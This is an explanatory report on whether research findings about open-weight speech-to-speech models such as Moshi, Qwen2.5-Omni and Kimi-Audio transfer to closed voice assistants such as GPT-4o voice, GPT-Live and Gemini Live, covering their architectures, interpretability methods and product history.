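# Whether findings on open voice models transfer to closed systems such as GPT-4o voice

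## Open and closed voice models, and what transfer between them means

A voice assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. The leading ones now run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. In the newer assistants, a single network takes in the speech and produces the spoken reply. Well-known voice assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice and Google's Gemini Live. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through Voice or dictation, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its current voice models.

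Both assistants run on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Other voice models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine what the network computes. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and inspect or change its workings. Examples include Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, Qwen2.5-Omni, from Alibaba, and Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the public, however, talks to the closed models. In what follows, transfer means that a finding made on one model also holds for another on which nobody tested it. How far one can expect transfer depends first of all on how alike the two systems are.

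### Three kinds of voice system

Suppose a user asks in a worried voice, "Can I take ibuprofen with", stops for a second to read a box's label, and then names a blood-pressure drug.

A cascade uses separate models in sequence. A speech recognition model transcribes the question, a text language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesis model reads it aloud. The language model receives only text, so the worry in the user's voice is lost, along with everything else the voice carries beyond the words, such as accent, age or the speaker's identity. Researchers call this paralinguistic information. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, and OpenAI concedes that the design lost information between models and made replies slow and stilted.

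A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one network that takes in audio and generates audio. The worried tone can now reach the part of the system that composes the answer, though the model may not use it. Responses are also much faster. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's training and safety, states that GPT-4o, the company's first model of this type, could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. But the network still waits for a signal that the user has finished, and in ChatGPT that signal was silence. If the user pauses for a second to read the label, the pause can end the turn, and the assistant then starts to talk about ibuprofen in general just as the user names the other drug.

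A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, with no separate detector to determine when it may start speaking. The network processes incoming sound continuously, and many times a second its output determines whether it speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. While the user reads the label, it can stay quiet or murmur "mhmm". GPT-Live, the full-duplex system now in ChatGPT, also uses delegation, which full-duplex operation does not require. If a question calls for a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a separate text model, keeps talking, and speaks the result when it arrives. The substance of an answer about drug interactions may therefore come from a model that never received the user's audio.

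### What the product names refer to

ChatGPT Voice has used all three designs. OpenAI released the cascade in September 2023, and it remained available for three years as an option called Standard. Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system, followed in the summer of 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live the default, with a full-size version for paying users and a smaller one for free accounts.

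"GPT-4o voice" is the common name for what people heard in Advanced Voice Mode. Strictly, it means the audio side of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained end to end on text, images and sound, so that one network processes every input and output. More loosely, it means whatever model ran behind Advanced Voice Mode over the next two years. In July 2026 that was still "a GPT-4o era model", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who had early access to its successor. The model changed over those years, so a measurement from August 2024 describes the version in use then. When OpenAI compared the old models with the new ones in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it used the latest versions of the old ones and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those published at launch.

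GPT-Live has changed faster. It launched with GPT-5.5 as the text model in the background. On September 9, OpenAI let users choose GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, and on October 15 it introduced GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. At the end of October, users could still choose Live, Advanced or Standard in the settings, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. On November 10, OpenAI announced that it would remove Advanced and Standard on December 11, 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) gives the same date. However, Exame's *ChatGPT encerra modo de voz Avançado; GPT-Live vira padrão* (2026) reports that live video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced Voice Mode's technology until GPT-Live supports them, and that OpenAI has set no date for that.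 OpenAI said practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT was already using the newest model by the time of the announcement. So a question about "the voice in ChatGPT" in December 2026 is nearly always about GPT-Live-1.1 or Quip, and "GPT-4o voice" refers to a system that OpenAI is retiring.

Gemini Live is also the name of a feature, the spoken mode of Google's Gemini app, and Google keeps replacing the model behind it. In December 2025 the model was an upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, according to Android Central's *Google's upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio model makes AI more conversational*. Google's next voice model came in March 2026, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Wu and Ding, 2026) presented it as the company's best so far. By September, Gemini Live was using Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking*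 (2026). Gemini 4 Live replaced it on December 2 (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, Android Authority). Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* gives the new model's initial delay as 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for the previous one. A test of "Gemini Live" from the spring of 2026 therefore describes a model the app no longer uses, and an undated claim about either product may also describe a model that has since been replaced.

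### What researchers can do with weights and without them

A language model is a stack of layers. As it processes speech or text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. A researcher who has the weights can run the model on a worried and a calm recording of the same sentence, save the activations at every layer, and compare them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from one layer of a model to predict a property, such as whether the speaker sounded worried. If the probe predicts correctly on recordings it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer. This does not show that the model uses the information when it answers.

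Normally, only the last layer's activation goes through the output step that scores every possible next word or word-piece. With the logit lens, a researcher sends a middle layer's activation through that step instead and sees which words score highest. For the drug question, this could show whether "ibuprofen" appears as a written word inside a model that received only sound. Not finding the word would be weaker evidence than finding it, because a middle layer may hold the word in a form that the output step cannot decode.

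Concept erasure changes a model's activations as well as reading them. The researcher finds the direction in activation space that carries a property, removes it, and lets the model continue. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is a direction of length one, so the result has no component along *v*. If the model now answers a worried speaker exactly as it answers a calm one, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the model was relying on *v*.

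None of this is possible on a closed model. Researchers can only send audio and score the replies, for example by giving the assistant the same words in two different voices. OpenAI tested GPT-4o largely this way. It turned existing written tests into speech with its own synthesis system and, in most cases, scored only the text of the reply. OpenAI listed the weaknesses of this method. Synthetic speech works badly for formulas and code, and it may not represent the intonation, background noise and crosstalk of real use. Scoring only the text also misses anything odd in the sound of the reply.

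The API gives outsiders somewhat more information and control than the app does. Since September 10, 2026, developers have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 directly. They receive a transcript of the user's speech and the text of the reply, and they choose the text model in the background, which may come from another company (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). A tester can therefore hold the voice model fixed and swap the text model. If a behaviour changes with the swap, it comes at least partly from the text model. Other sources are harder to separate from outside. OpenAI runs system-level filters and monitors alongside GPT-Live that check the conversation as it unfolds and can break off a reply. OpenAI reports that the testers it engaged to attack the model worked with these safeguards switched off. Ordinary users cannot switch them off, so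 when they hear a refusal they cannot easily tell whether it came from the voice model's training, a filter or the model to which the voice model delegated.

### When a finding transfers

A finding transfers from one system to another when its cause is present in both and nothing in the second system cancels the effect. Similar speech or test scores are poor evidence of this, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Judging whether a finding transfers therefore requires asking what caused it.

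Architecture is the easiest cause to reason about, because some results follow from which parts a system has and what passes between them. A cascade that passes only a transcript to its language model cannot respond to tone of voice, however that model was trained. Training data is harder to reason about, since developers rarely describe it in detail. If a model misunderstands an accent because its training recordings contained little of it, that failure is not evidence about a model trained on other recordings. Initialisation is the state from which training starts. Many open speech models started as finished text models, and some of the behaviour researchers observe in them may be left over from that. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as trained end to end, but this does not establish whether it also started from a text model.

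Scale, meaning model size and the amount of data, affects the transfer of abilities and failures differently. If a small open model can do something, a much larger closed one probably can too, but greater scale may remove the small model's failures. Safety training is the cause of differences most specific to each developer, because each company chooses which requests its model should refuse and how.

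With open models, researchers can tell these causes apart by comparing two models that differ in one respect, or by retraining a model with one thing changed. A result that recurs in open models of different design, size and data is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of any of them, so it is more likely to transfer than a result from a single model. To find out whether the cause is also present in a closed system, outsiders have to rely on the developer's disclosures or test a prediction that would fail if the cause were absent.

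A finding about pauses illustrates this rule. An open model that starts to answer after a fixed stretch of silence will cut off a speaker who stops to think. The silence detector causes this, regardless of the network behind it. Advanced Voice Mode also relied on silence to decide when to answer, so the finding should transfer to it, and OpenAI describes the same fault. The finding should not transfer to GPT-Live, which has no such detector. Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found almost 80% fewer interruptions with GPT-Live-1 than with earlier turn-based systems, though this is a customer's early result that OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI still warns on its help page that long pauses may cause Live to respond. If they do, the likely cause is the timing that the network learned, and research on silence detectors would not show how to fix it.

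Speaker identification is a case where transfer should fail. Suppose that an open model, given a clip of a celebrity saying something unremarkable, names the celebrity on request. Its developers may never have trained it to decline. OpenAI did train GPT-4o to decline, and according to the system card, the share of such requests that the model correctly refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The open model's behaviour is therefore no reason to expect the same from GPT-4o. But if a probe can read the speaker's identity from the open model's activations, that finding might well hold for GPT-4o, because training a model not to name speakers need not remove their identity from its activations. OpenAI's refusal rates measure only replies, so they can't show whether the identity is still there.

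## How open speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound

Open-weight voice models differ in their parts and in what those parts pass to each other, so a finding about one may not hold even for another open model. However, they all face the same mismatch in length between audio and text. One second of recorded speech contains many thousands of numbers, while its transcript has only three or four text tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model reads and predicts.

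The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the various designs as versions of one pipeline. An encoder compresses the waveform into a shorter sequence, and an adapter reshapes that sequence to suit the language model. The language model then generates text, speech units or both, and a decoder turns the speech units into sound.

The encoder can turn each slice of sound into a continuous vector, which is a list of numbers that can take any value, or into one or more discrete audio tokens, each an entry in a fixed list. A model can read and predict these tokens much as it does text. According to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), continuous vectors are better suited to preserving fine acoustic detail, while discrete tokens match the format that language models already use.

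Arora and colleagues also sort models by what they generate. Some produce only speech, some take in speech but answer only in text, and some generate speech and text together. Moshi, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio are in the third group. All three started from a text backbone, a text language model whose weights the developers reused, but they work quite differently inside.

### Moshi

Kyutai's *Moshi open-source release* (2024) lists three main components: Helium, a text language model; Mimi, a neural audio codec; and an architecture that keeps the user's audio and the model's audio on separate channels. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) explains how the components fit together.

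A neural codec consists of one network that compresses sound and another that reconstructs it. The codec Mimi takes in 24,000 sound samples per second and turns every 80 milliseconds into one frame, producing 12.5 frames per second. It doesn't use later audio to process a frame, so it can run during a live conversation. Each frame starts as a vector of 512 numbers, which Mimi replaces with eight tokens. To choose a token, it compares a vector with a codebook, a list of 2,048 vectors learned in training, and uses the index of the closest entry as the token.

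A single entry out of 2,048 can only roughly match a slice of speech, so codecs such as Mimi repeat the step, which is called residual vector quantisation. Let *r*₀ be the original vector. At level *i*, the codec picks the codebook entry *c*ᵢ closest to *r*ᵢ₋₁ and computes the remaining error, *r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ − *c*ᵢ. The next level encodes that error with its own codebook. The sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … approximates the original vector, and each further level makes the approximation finer.

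In Mimi, seven of the eight tokens, which Kyutai calls acoustic tokens, form such a chain. Kyutai trained the other token, the semantic token, to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech model. It tested this token on pronunciation more than meaning, by measuring how often the token's vectors failed to distinguish short sound sequences such as "beg" and "bag". The error rate was 23.3% without WavLM. It fell to 6.5% with WavLM and the semantic token as the first link of the chain, but listeners rated the reconstructed speech lower. Moving the semantic token out of the chain improved the sound and raised the error rate only to 8.1%.

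For each frame, Moshi's language model works with three streams: eight tokens for the user's speech, eight for Moshi's own speech, and one text token for the words Moshi is speaking. The user's speech has no text stream because Kyutai considered real-time transcription difficult, and relying on a separate speech recogniser would have defeated the purpose of a speech-to-speech model.

Two networks generate the output. The Temporal Transformer, a large network that starts from Helium's weights, runs once per frame. The Depth Transformer, a much smaller one, then fills in the codebooks. If *t* is the frame's text token and *a*₁ to *a*₈ are the audio tokens of Moshi's speech, the steps are:

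- *z* = Temporal(all tokens of all earlier frames)
- *t* is drawn from a distribution computed from *z*
- *a*₁ is drawn from Depth(*z*, *t*), *a*₂ from Depth(*z*, *t*, *a*₁), and so on up to *a*₈

The vector *z* summarizes the conversation so far, including the user's most recent sound. In each frame, Moshi first selects a text token, which depends only on *z*, and then selects audio tokens, each of which depends on *z*, the text token and the audio tokens before it.

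Kyutai tested the Depth Transformer by replacing it with separate output layers that predicted all eight audio tokens. At a delay short enough for conversation, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 135.4 with the separate layers and 36.8 with the Depth Transformer. At a delay of 640 milliseconds the two versions were almost equal, at 42.2 and 40.3. So the Depth Transformer is useful mainly when a system has to answer quickly.

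In Kyutai's final model, the acoustic tokens for a slice of sound come one frame after its semantic token, which makes the generated speech more coherent. The model also needs one frame to take in sound, so its theoretical response time is two frames, or 160 milliseconds. In practice, it is about 200 milliseconds.

### One second of speech in Moshi

Suppose that the user with the question about ibuprofen speaks for one second while Moshi stays quiet. The microphone delivers 24,000 samples, which Mimi turns into 12.5 frames. (Two seconds give exactly 25.) Moshi then handles the following tokens:

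| Stream | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's speech | 8 | 100 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| Moshi's text | 1 | 12.5 | Temporal Transformer |
| Moshi's speech | 8 | 100 | Depth Transformer |
| Total | 17 | 212.5 | |

Each token selects one of 2,048 entries and so carries 11 bits, which means the 100 tokens for one second of the user's speech hold 1,100 bits. The language model receives only what those bits preserve of the voice.

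Moshi produces 100 audio tokens per second even when it is quiet. These tokens decode into near-silence, and the text stream fills with padding, a token that stands for no word. Even when Moshi speaks, about 65% of its text slots contain padding, because English needs far fewer than the 12.5 slots available each second. A special token marks the end of the padding before a word starts. The network starts speaking by predicting this token, and anyone with the weights can make it start immediately by forcing the token.

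Splitting the work between the two networks also saves computation. If one network processed every token in sequence, five minutes of a single audio stream would take 30,000 steps. The Temporal Transformer needs 3,750, one per frame, and can take up to 80 milliseconds per step without falling behind the conversation.

### What Moshi's text stream does

Moshi's text stream, which Kyutai calls Inner Monologue, is a running transcript of the model's own speech, not the silent reasoning its name may suggest. *RetroThinker* (2026) also describes it as transcripts aligned with the speech word by word. To create the stream for training, Kyutai transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and placed each word at the frame where it begins.

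This transcript makes a large difference to what Moshi can answer. Kyutai compared versions trained with and without it on three sets of spoken questions, and also gave Helium the same questions in writing:

| Correct answers | Web Questions | LlaMA-Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without text stream | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Moshi with text stream | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, written questions | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

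The text stream roughly triples accuracy while adding only one token per frame. Because the comparison varies the text stream, it is good evidence that the stream causes the improvement in Moshi. This is probably because Helium learned its facts as text, and predicting text gives the speech model better access to them. If so, the benefit should be smaller in a model that learned more of its knowledge from audio, but Kyutai's experiment does not test that. Défossez and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on TriviaQA to Moshi's trouble with long or oddly constructed questions, which its conversational training data did not contain.

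Whichever of the text and audio streams runs ahead determines the other. If the text is ahead, it determines what the voice says, and the model works as a speech synthesiser. If the audio is ahead, the text follows from the sound, and the model works as a speech recogniser. Kyutai obtained both from the same architecture and training objective by changing the delay between the streams. Knowing that a closed model generates text as it speaks would therefore not establish that the text controls the speech.

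### Qwen2.5-Omni

Qwen2.5-Omni takes in continuous vectors and produces tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model first converts sound into a mel-spectrogram, which records the energy in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder initialised from Whisper compresses the spectrogram into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. These vectors go to the Thinker, a language model initialised from Alibaba's text model Qwen2.5.

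The Thinker generates only text, which a second network, the Talker, turns into speech. The Talker receives both the text tokens that the Thinker has selected and the Thinker's activations. According to Alibaba, the Talker needs the activations because speech has to begin before the sentence is complete, and they carry information about the tone of what is coming. It also needs the tokens because the activations represent meaning better than sound. Two words that sound quite different may have very similar activations, and the token determines which one to pronounce.

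The Talker outputs audio tokens. Another network converts them block by block into a mel-spectrogram, and a vocoder network turns the spectrogram into an audio waveform. While generating a block, the converter can use the two blocks before it and the one after it, so playback has to wait for some of the tokens that follow. The Talker can start before the Thinker finishes its answer, so speech follows shortly after the text.

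At least one outside test found the released model far too slow for conversation. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about two seconds of computation for each second of speech on a single high-end graphics processor, and a delay of about 13 seconds before the first sound. It also found that the Talker did not output audio incrementally, although Alibaba's report describes a design that does.

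Alibaba also did not supply a voice activity detector for Qwen2.5-Omni. A conversation needs this program to determine whether someone is speaking, so Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) had to add one from another open model, Freeze-Omni, when they compared Qwen2.5-Omni with other voice models in *PersonaPlex*. The results of a test of how Qwen2.5-Omni handles pauses therefore depend partly on which detector the testers attached.

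### Kimi-Audio

Kimi-Audio represents each recording as both discrete tokens and continuous vectors, according to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025). A network trained for speech recognition produces 12.5 audio tokens per second from a single codebook. Whisper produces 50 continuous vectors per second, which an adapter reduces to 12.5. For each 80-millisecond slice, the model's input is the sum *x* = *E*(*a*) + *c*, where *E*(*a*) is the vector that stands for token *a*, and *c* is the continuous vector from the adapter. The tokens capture mainly the linguistic content, and the continuous vectors supply acoustic detail that the tokens lose.

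This sequence passes through a stack of shared layers, then through two parallel heads with their own layers, one predicting text tokens and the other audio tokens. Moonshot AI initialised the shared layers and the text head from a Qwen2.5 model, and the audio head with random weights. At each step, the model receives the sum of the text and audio tokens it has just produced, so each head's output can influence what the other produces later.

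Moonshot AI found the first few audio tokens hard to predict, because the model had to determine a word and its sound at the same time. It therefore placed six blank tokens before the audio, so that the audio starts six tokens after the text. Those tokens correspond to 480 milliseconds of speech, but users may wait less because the model can generate them faster than that.

In Moonshot AI's model, a separate decoder turns the audio tokens into a mel-spectrogram and then into sound. Moonshot AI fine-tuned this decoder on recordings of a single voice actor. Since the audio tokens come from a speech recogniser's codebook, the character of the voice probably comes largely from the decoder. In Moshi, it is determined by acoustic tokens that the language model itself produces. A researcher studying how a model controls the sound of its voice would therefore have to examine different components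 in the two models.

Kimi-Audio is turn-based. In Moonshot AI's own service, the model starts generating a reply only when a voice activity detector on the server indicates that the user has stopped speaking.

### How the three designs compare

| | Moshi | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Discrete: 8 audio tokens every 80 ms | Continuous: one vector about every 40 ms | Both: one audio token plus one vector every 80 ms |
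| Output | Text token, then 8 audio tokens in each frame | Text from the Thinker, audio tokens from the Talker | Text and audio tokens from parallel heads |
| Timing of text | Alongside speech, first within each frame | Before speech, by a short lead | Alongside speech, six tokens ahead |
| Text backbone | Helium | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 |
| Conversation | Full-duplex | Turn-based, with an added detector | Turn-based, with a detector on the server |

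These differences matter for transfer because they could change the result of an experiment, such as replacing one word in the text a model generates and checking whether the spoken word changes too. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the spoken word should nearly always change, because the Talker relies on the text token for pronunciation. In Moshi, the audio tokens depend on the text token but also on *z*, which may still make the original word more likely. In Kimi-Audio, the audio head uses the output of the shared layers, which receive the altered token but also contain everything else the model has computed. These predictions are based on the architectures, not on measurements. Confirming the prediction for Qwen2.5-Omni would not show how the other two models behave, let alone a closed one.

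Shared components can make results look more general than they are. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio both started from Qwen2.5 models and use Whisper on the input side. A pattern found in both may come from these shared components and have little to do with speech models in general. Moshi is a more useful comparison because it has a different text backbone and encodes sound differently, although Kyutai also used Whisper to transcribe Moshi's training data.

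Some studies test only part of a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), a study of conversation in meetings, used only the Thinker of Qwen2.5-Omni and of its successor, so the models answered only in text. Its results concern speech language models in the broad sense, meaning models that take in speech. They might transfer to how a closed assistant understands meetings, but they are not evidence of how the assistant talks.

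The text that a model generates can serve different purposes. Qwen2.5-Omni speaks whatever the Thinker writes. In a comparison in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025), a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni solved problems correctly by reading its entire reasoning aloud, which could take tens of seconds. Mini-Omni-Reasoner itself mixes reasoning tokens with answer tokens and voices only the answer, which halved the response time. Moshi's text stream, by contrast, contains only the words it speaks. Researchers reporting a finding about "internal text" therefore need to specify whether the model speaks all of it.

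### Later open models

PersonaPlex, from the chip company NVIDIA, keeps Moshi's architecture and starts from its weights. It adds a prompt that sets a role and a voice before the conversation begins. The developers set the role by feeding written instructions into the model's own text stream while its audio stream stays silent. They set the voice by feeding a short recording into the model's audio stream while its text stream holds padding. During both steps, a steady tone replaces the user's audio.

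The extra training took six hours on eight graphics processors. Roy and colleagues report that the average rating in a test of customer-service roles, scored by GPT-4o, rose from 1.75 for Moshi to 4.48 for PersonaPlex. Moshi's poor result therefore came from its training, not from a limit of the architecture. Even if a closed system used Moshi's design, one could not predict from Moshi how well that system would follow a role.

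Other models that researchers call full-duplex are less similar to Moshi. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex models, includes BayLing-Duplex, which handles user speech, its own text and its own speech in a single model. It also includes DuplexCascade, a cascade in which a language model controls turn-taking, and Freeze-Omni, which relies on voice activity detection. Freeze-Omni would not count as full-duplex under the stricter definition used here, which excludes separate detectors. A claim about "open full-duplex models" based on the whole list may therefore combine results from systems that decide when to speak in different ways.

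Alibaba changed its own design more than NVIDIA changed Moshi's. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a new encoder, trained from scratch to replace Whisper, that outputs 12.5 vectors per second. The Talker now predicts several codebooks per frame. Its main network predicts the first, and a small additional network predicts the rest, much as Moshi's Depth Transformer does. A simpler decoder can turn each frame into sound immediately. Alibaba calculates that, under ideal conditions, the first sound comes 234 milliseconds after the input ends: 72 for preparing the input, 88 for the Thinker's first text token, 57 for the Talker's first audio token, 14 for the remaining codebooks and 3 for decoding.

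Qwen3-Omni also changed the link between Thinker and Talker. The Talker now receives the Thinker's text instead of its activations for that text, along with features from the audio and video input. Alibaba argues that tokens and activations carry practically the same information about written content, although its earlier report had justified the activations as a source of tone. A finding that changing the Thinker's text activations alters the Talker's tone of voice in Qwen2.5-Omni would therefore not automatically carry over to Qwen3-Omni, which lacks that direct route. The new design also lets developers place a safety filter between the two to check or replace the text before the Talker speaks it.

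The design families have become harder to tell apart. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) links the audio tokens used to train Qwen3-Omni's Talker to Mimi, Moshi's codec. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model that has a Thinker and a Talker, takes in continuous vectors and outputs Mimi tokens. Findings about Mimi's tokens may therefore apply to models that otherwise resemble Qwen2.5-Omni, but findings about how Moshi handles two simultaneous audio streams would not.

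Qwen3.5-Omni, from April 2026, instead has its Talker interleave text and audio tokens in a single sequence. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) states that, at every point in a reply, the ratio of audio tokens to text tokens so far must not exceed the ratio for the whole reply. If a reply has 4 text tokens and 12 audio tokens, at most 3 audio tokens can appear before the second text token, and at most 6 before the third. This keeps the speech from getting ahead of the text, and Alibaba reports fewer skipped words and mispronunciations as a result. The model can also tell from what users say whether they mean to interrupt, which gives it some of the turn-taking ability that Qwen2.5-Omni lacked.

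Alibaba released weights for Qwen3-Omni, but its report on Qwen3.5-Omni offers access through an API, which does not expose the model's activations.

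## What is known and inferred about the architecture of closed voice systems

Most of what outsiders know about the architecture of a closed voice system comes from its developer. OpenAI and Google publish announcements, safety reports, engineering posts and programmers' guides, but these give far less detail than Kyutai or Alibaba gave about their open models. In this section, a claim is disclosed if the developer has stated it, even though outsiders cannot confirm it. It is inferred if it rests on observable evidence that could have other explanations, such as how a company bills for audio, and anything else about the architecture is treated as unknown.

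### GPT-4o voice

OpenAI describes GPT-4o as a single autoregressive network for text, images and sound, meaning it generates output piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. OpenAI's system card does not explain how the network represents sound, whether it generates text alongside speech, or how large it is.

Advanced Voice Mode placed this network behind a turn detector. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an OpenAI engineering post, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe such detectors as tiny models that had to act before the much larger language model could start work. Waiting longer to avoid cutting users off made replies feel slow. The detector in ChatGPT relied on silence, so both pauses and background noise could cause errors.

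According to OpenAI, the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models, while Advanced Voice Mode processed and generated audio within a single model. This difference matters for transfer because only a cascade necessarily discards the user's tone of voice. Some accounts of GPT-Live obscure it. Educative's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live (Real-Time Voice AI)* (2026) presents the new system as a replacement for the traditional pipeline of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis, which could lead a reader to conclude that Advanced Voice Mode was also a cascade. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI also advertises GPT-Live-1 to developers as an improvement on chained systems, which many businesses still use.

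During testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o on rare occasions unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. Information about that voice must therefore have reached whatever part of GPT-4o produced the sound. Kimi-Audio would be unlikely to make this mistake, because Moonshot AI fine-tuned its decoder on a single voice actor. OpenAI also reports that, in the later stages of training, it used a voice sample in the system message, the instructions placed before a conversation, to set the voice of the ideal replies. PersonaPlex similarly sets its voice with a short recording. GPT-4o may generate detailed acoustic tokens, as Moshi does, but a separate decoder that copies a voice from a sample could also produce the imitation.

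### GPT-Realtime-2

Developers building their own voice products with OpenAI's technology have mostly used a different line of models. GPT-Realtime-2, released on May 7, 2026, is a speech-to-speech model in OpenAI's Realtime API. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls it the company's first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", a claim about performance that does not establish that OpenAI built the model from GPT-5.

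The model can use up to 128,000 tokens of context, four times the previous limit. Developers can choose among five levels of reasoning effort and can have the model say something like "let me check that" before its main answer. The adjustable effort suggests that the model generates reasoning it does not voice, much as the open Mini-Omni-Reasoner does. OpenAI does not disclose whether this reasoning is text, or whether the model finishes it before speaking or continues while it speaks.

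GPT-Realtime-2 is turn-based. In its guide to voice costs, OpenAI describes a Realtime conversation as a series of turns, each of which triggers a response. The developer's program can request the response, or a voice activity detector can trigger it. The model then receives the whole conversation again, although it can reuse some earlier computation.

GPT-Realtime-2 is probably not the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI does not identify it as that model, and Willison describes the Advanced Voice Mode model as one from the GPT-4o era. A researcher who tests GPT-Realtime-2 through the API is therefore testing a closed voice model of the same general type. Although both models come from OpenAI, the researcher would still need to argue that the results transfer to the model ChatGPT users heard, as with results from open models.

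### How GPT-Live handles a conversation

OpenAI has disclosed more about GPT-Live than about its earlier systems, though mainly about the system around the voice model. According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live sends audio to the model continuously, with no turn detector in the audio path, which makes timing harder to engineer. A turn-based system could tolerate some variation in when a recording arrived, but a live system has to deliver every audio frame on schedule, or the user hears a gap. OpenAI therefore separated the audio path from web searches, tools and other application work, so that a slow search doesn't hold up the conversation. The audio travels over WebRTC, an established protocol for live calls, which can stretch sound slightly when data arrives late and then speed up playback to catch up. Outsiders who time GPT-Live's pauses from a recording are therefore measuring the effects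 of the network and playback as well as the model.

The model also has to keep its state, since no new turn gives it a chance to start afresh. For each token it has processed, it stores intermediate results called keys and values, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. In a long conversation, the context would eventually exceed the model's limit, so the system compacts it. Compaction changes the earlier context and makes the stored results useless. To avoid a pause while the model recomputes them, OpenAI uses two copies of the model:

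1. The first copy continues the conversation.
2. The system compacts the context and loads it into a second copy.
3. Both copies run in parallel until the second has caught up.
4. The system switches to the second copy without interrupting the audio.

Uberti and Malkani do not specify what survives compaction. If what survives is mainly text, the model loses the worried tone of something the user said half an hour earlier, even if it could use that tone at the time. Experiments on open models often use short clips, which would not reveal this loss. A similar loss can occur when a developer closes a session and resumes it later. In OpenAI's example, the new session starts from a written note about the task, so it contains no earlier audio. Developers can instead continue from a stored session, but OpenAI's guide does not specify whether that preserves the audio.

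Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI sent a growing share of real ChatGPT Voice sessions to both it and Advanced Voice Mode, but users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. The engineers learned to measure capacity by how many simultaneous conversations the system could keep on schedule, rather than how many requests a graphics processor could handle. This fits a model that computes throughout a session, including during silence, as Moshi does.

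Pricing also suggests that GPT-Live uses computing power during silence. OpenAI charges for GPT-Live by the second, whether or not anyone is speaking, while the Realtime API's voice activity detector filters out silence before billing. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that since November developers have been able to let the model stop after 5 to 60 seconds of inactivity, which lowers the price from $0.05 to $0.02 per minute. OpenAI would have reason to offer this if silence used computing power. But keeping a connection open also costs money, and companies set prices for commercial reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

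### How the conversation becomes messages

Much of the software around GPT-Live, including the chat display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems, is still designed for separate messages from a user and an assistant. An application server therefore divides the continuous conversation into messages, using partial transcripts and the timing of the speech to infer whose turn it is to speak.

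The newest message is provisional, and the server can change its wording, timing and speaker attribution as more speech arrives. The server finalises the message once one speaker has held the floor long enough. If the assistant murmurs "mm hmm" while the user is talking, the server may not turn this into a message, but a longer interjection often becomes one. ChatGPT shows the provisional version on screen, while the analytics systems receive the final one.

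The server edits the written history of a GPT-Live conversation and may leave out or move some interruptions and murmurs. Researchers could use this history to study what the assistant said, but they would need the audio to count interruptions or murmurs.

### How GPT-Live delegates

When a voice session opens, the application server also starts a session with a frontier model, one of OpenAI's most capable text models, and has it process the conversation's initial context. That session stays open for every request the voice model later delegates. OpenAI also adjusted the frontier model's reasoning effort, output limits and tools to get results sooner. The same model may therefore answer differently in ChatGPT Voice than in a typed chat, and a written test of GPT-5.5 would only approximate what it contributed to a spoken answer. At launch, the free version of GPT-Live and the Instant setting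 of the full version delegated to GPT-5.5 Instant, while the Medium and High settings used GPT-5.5 Thinking.

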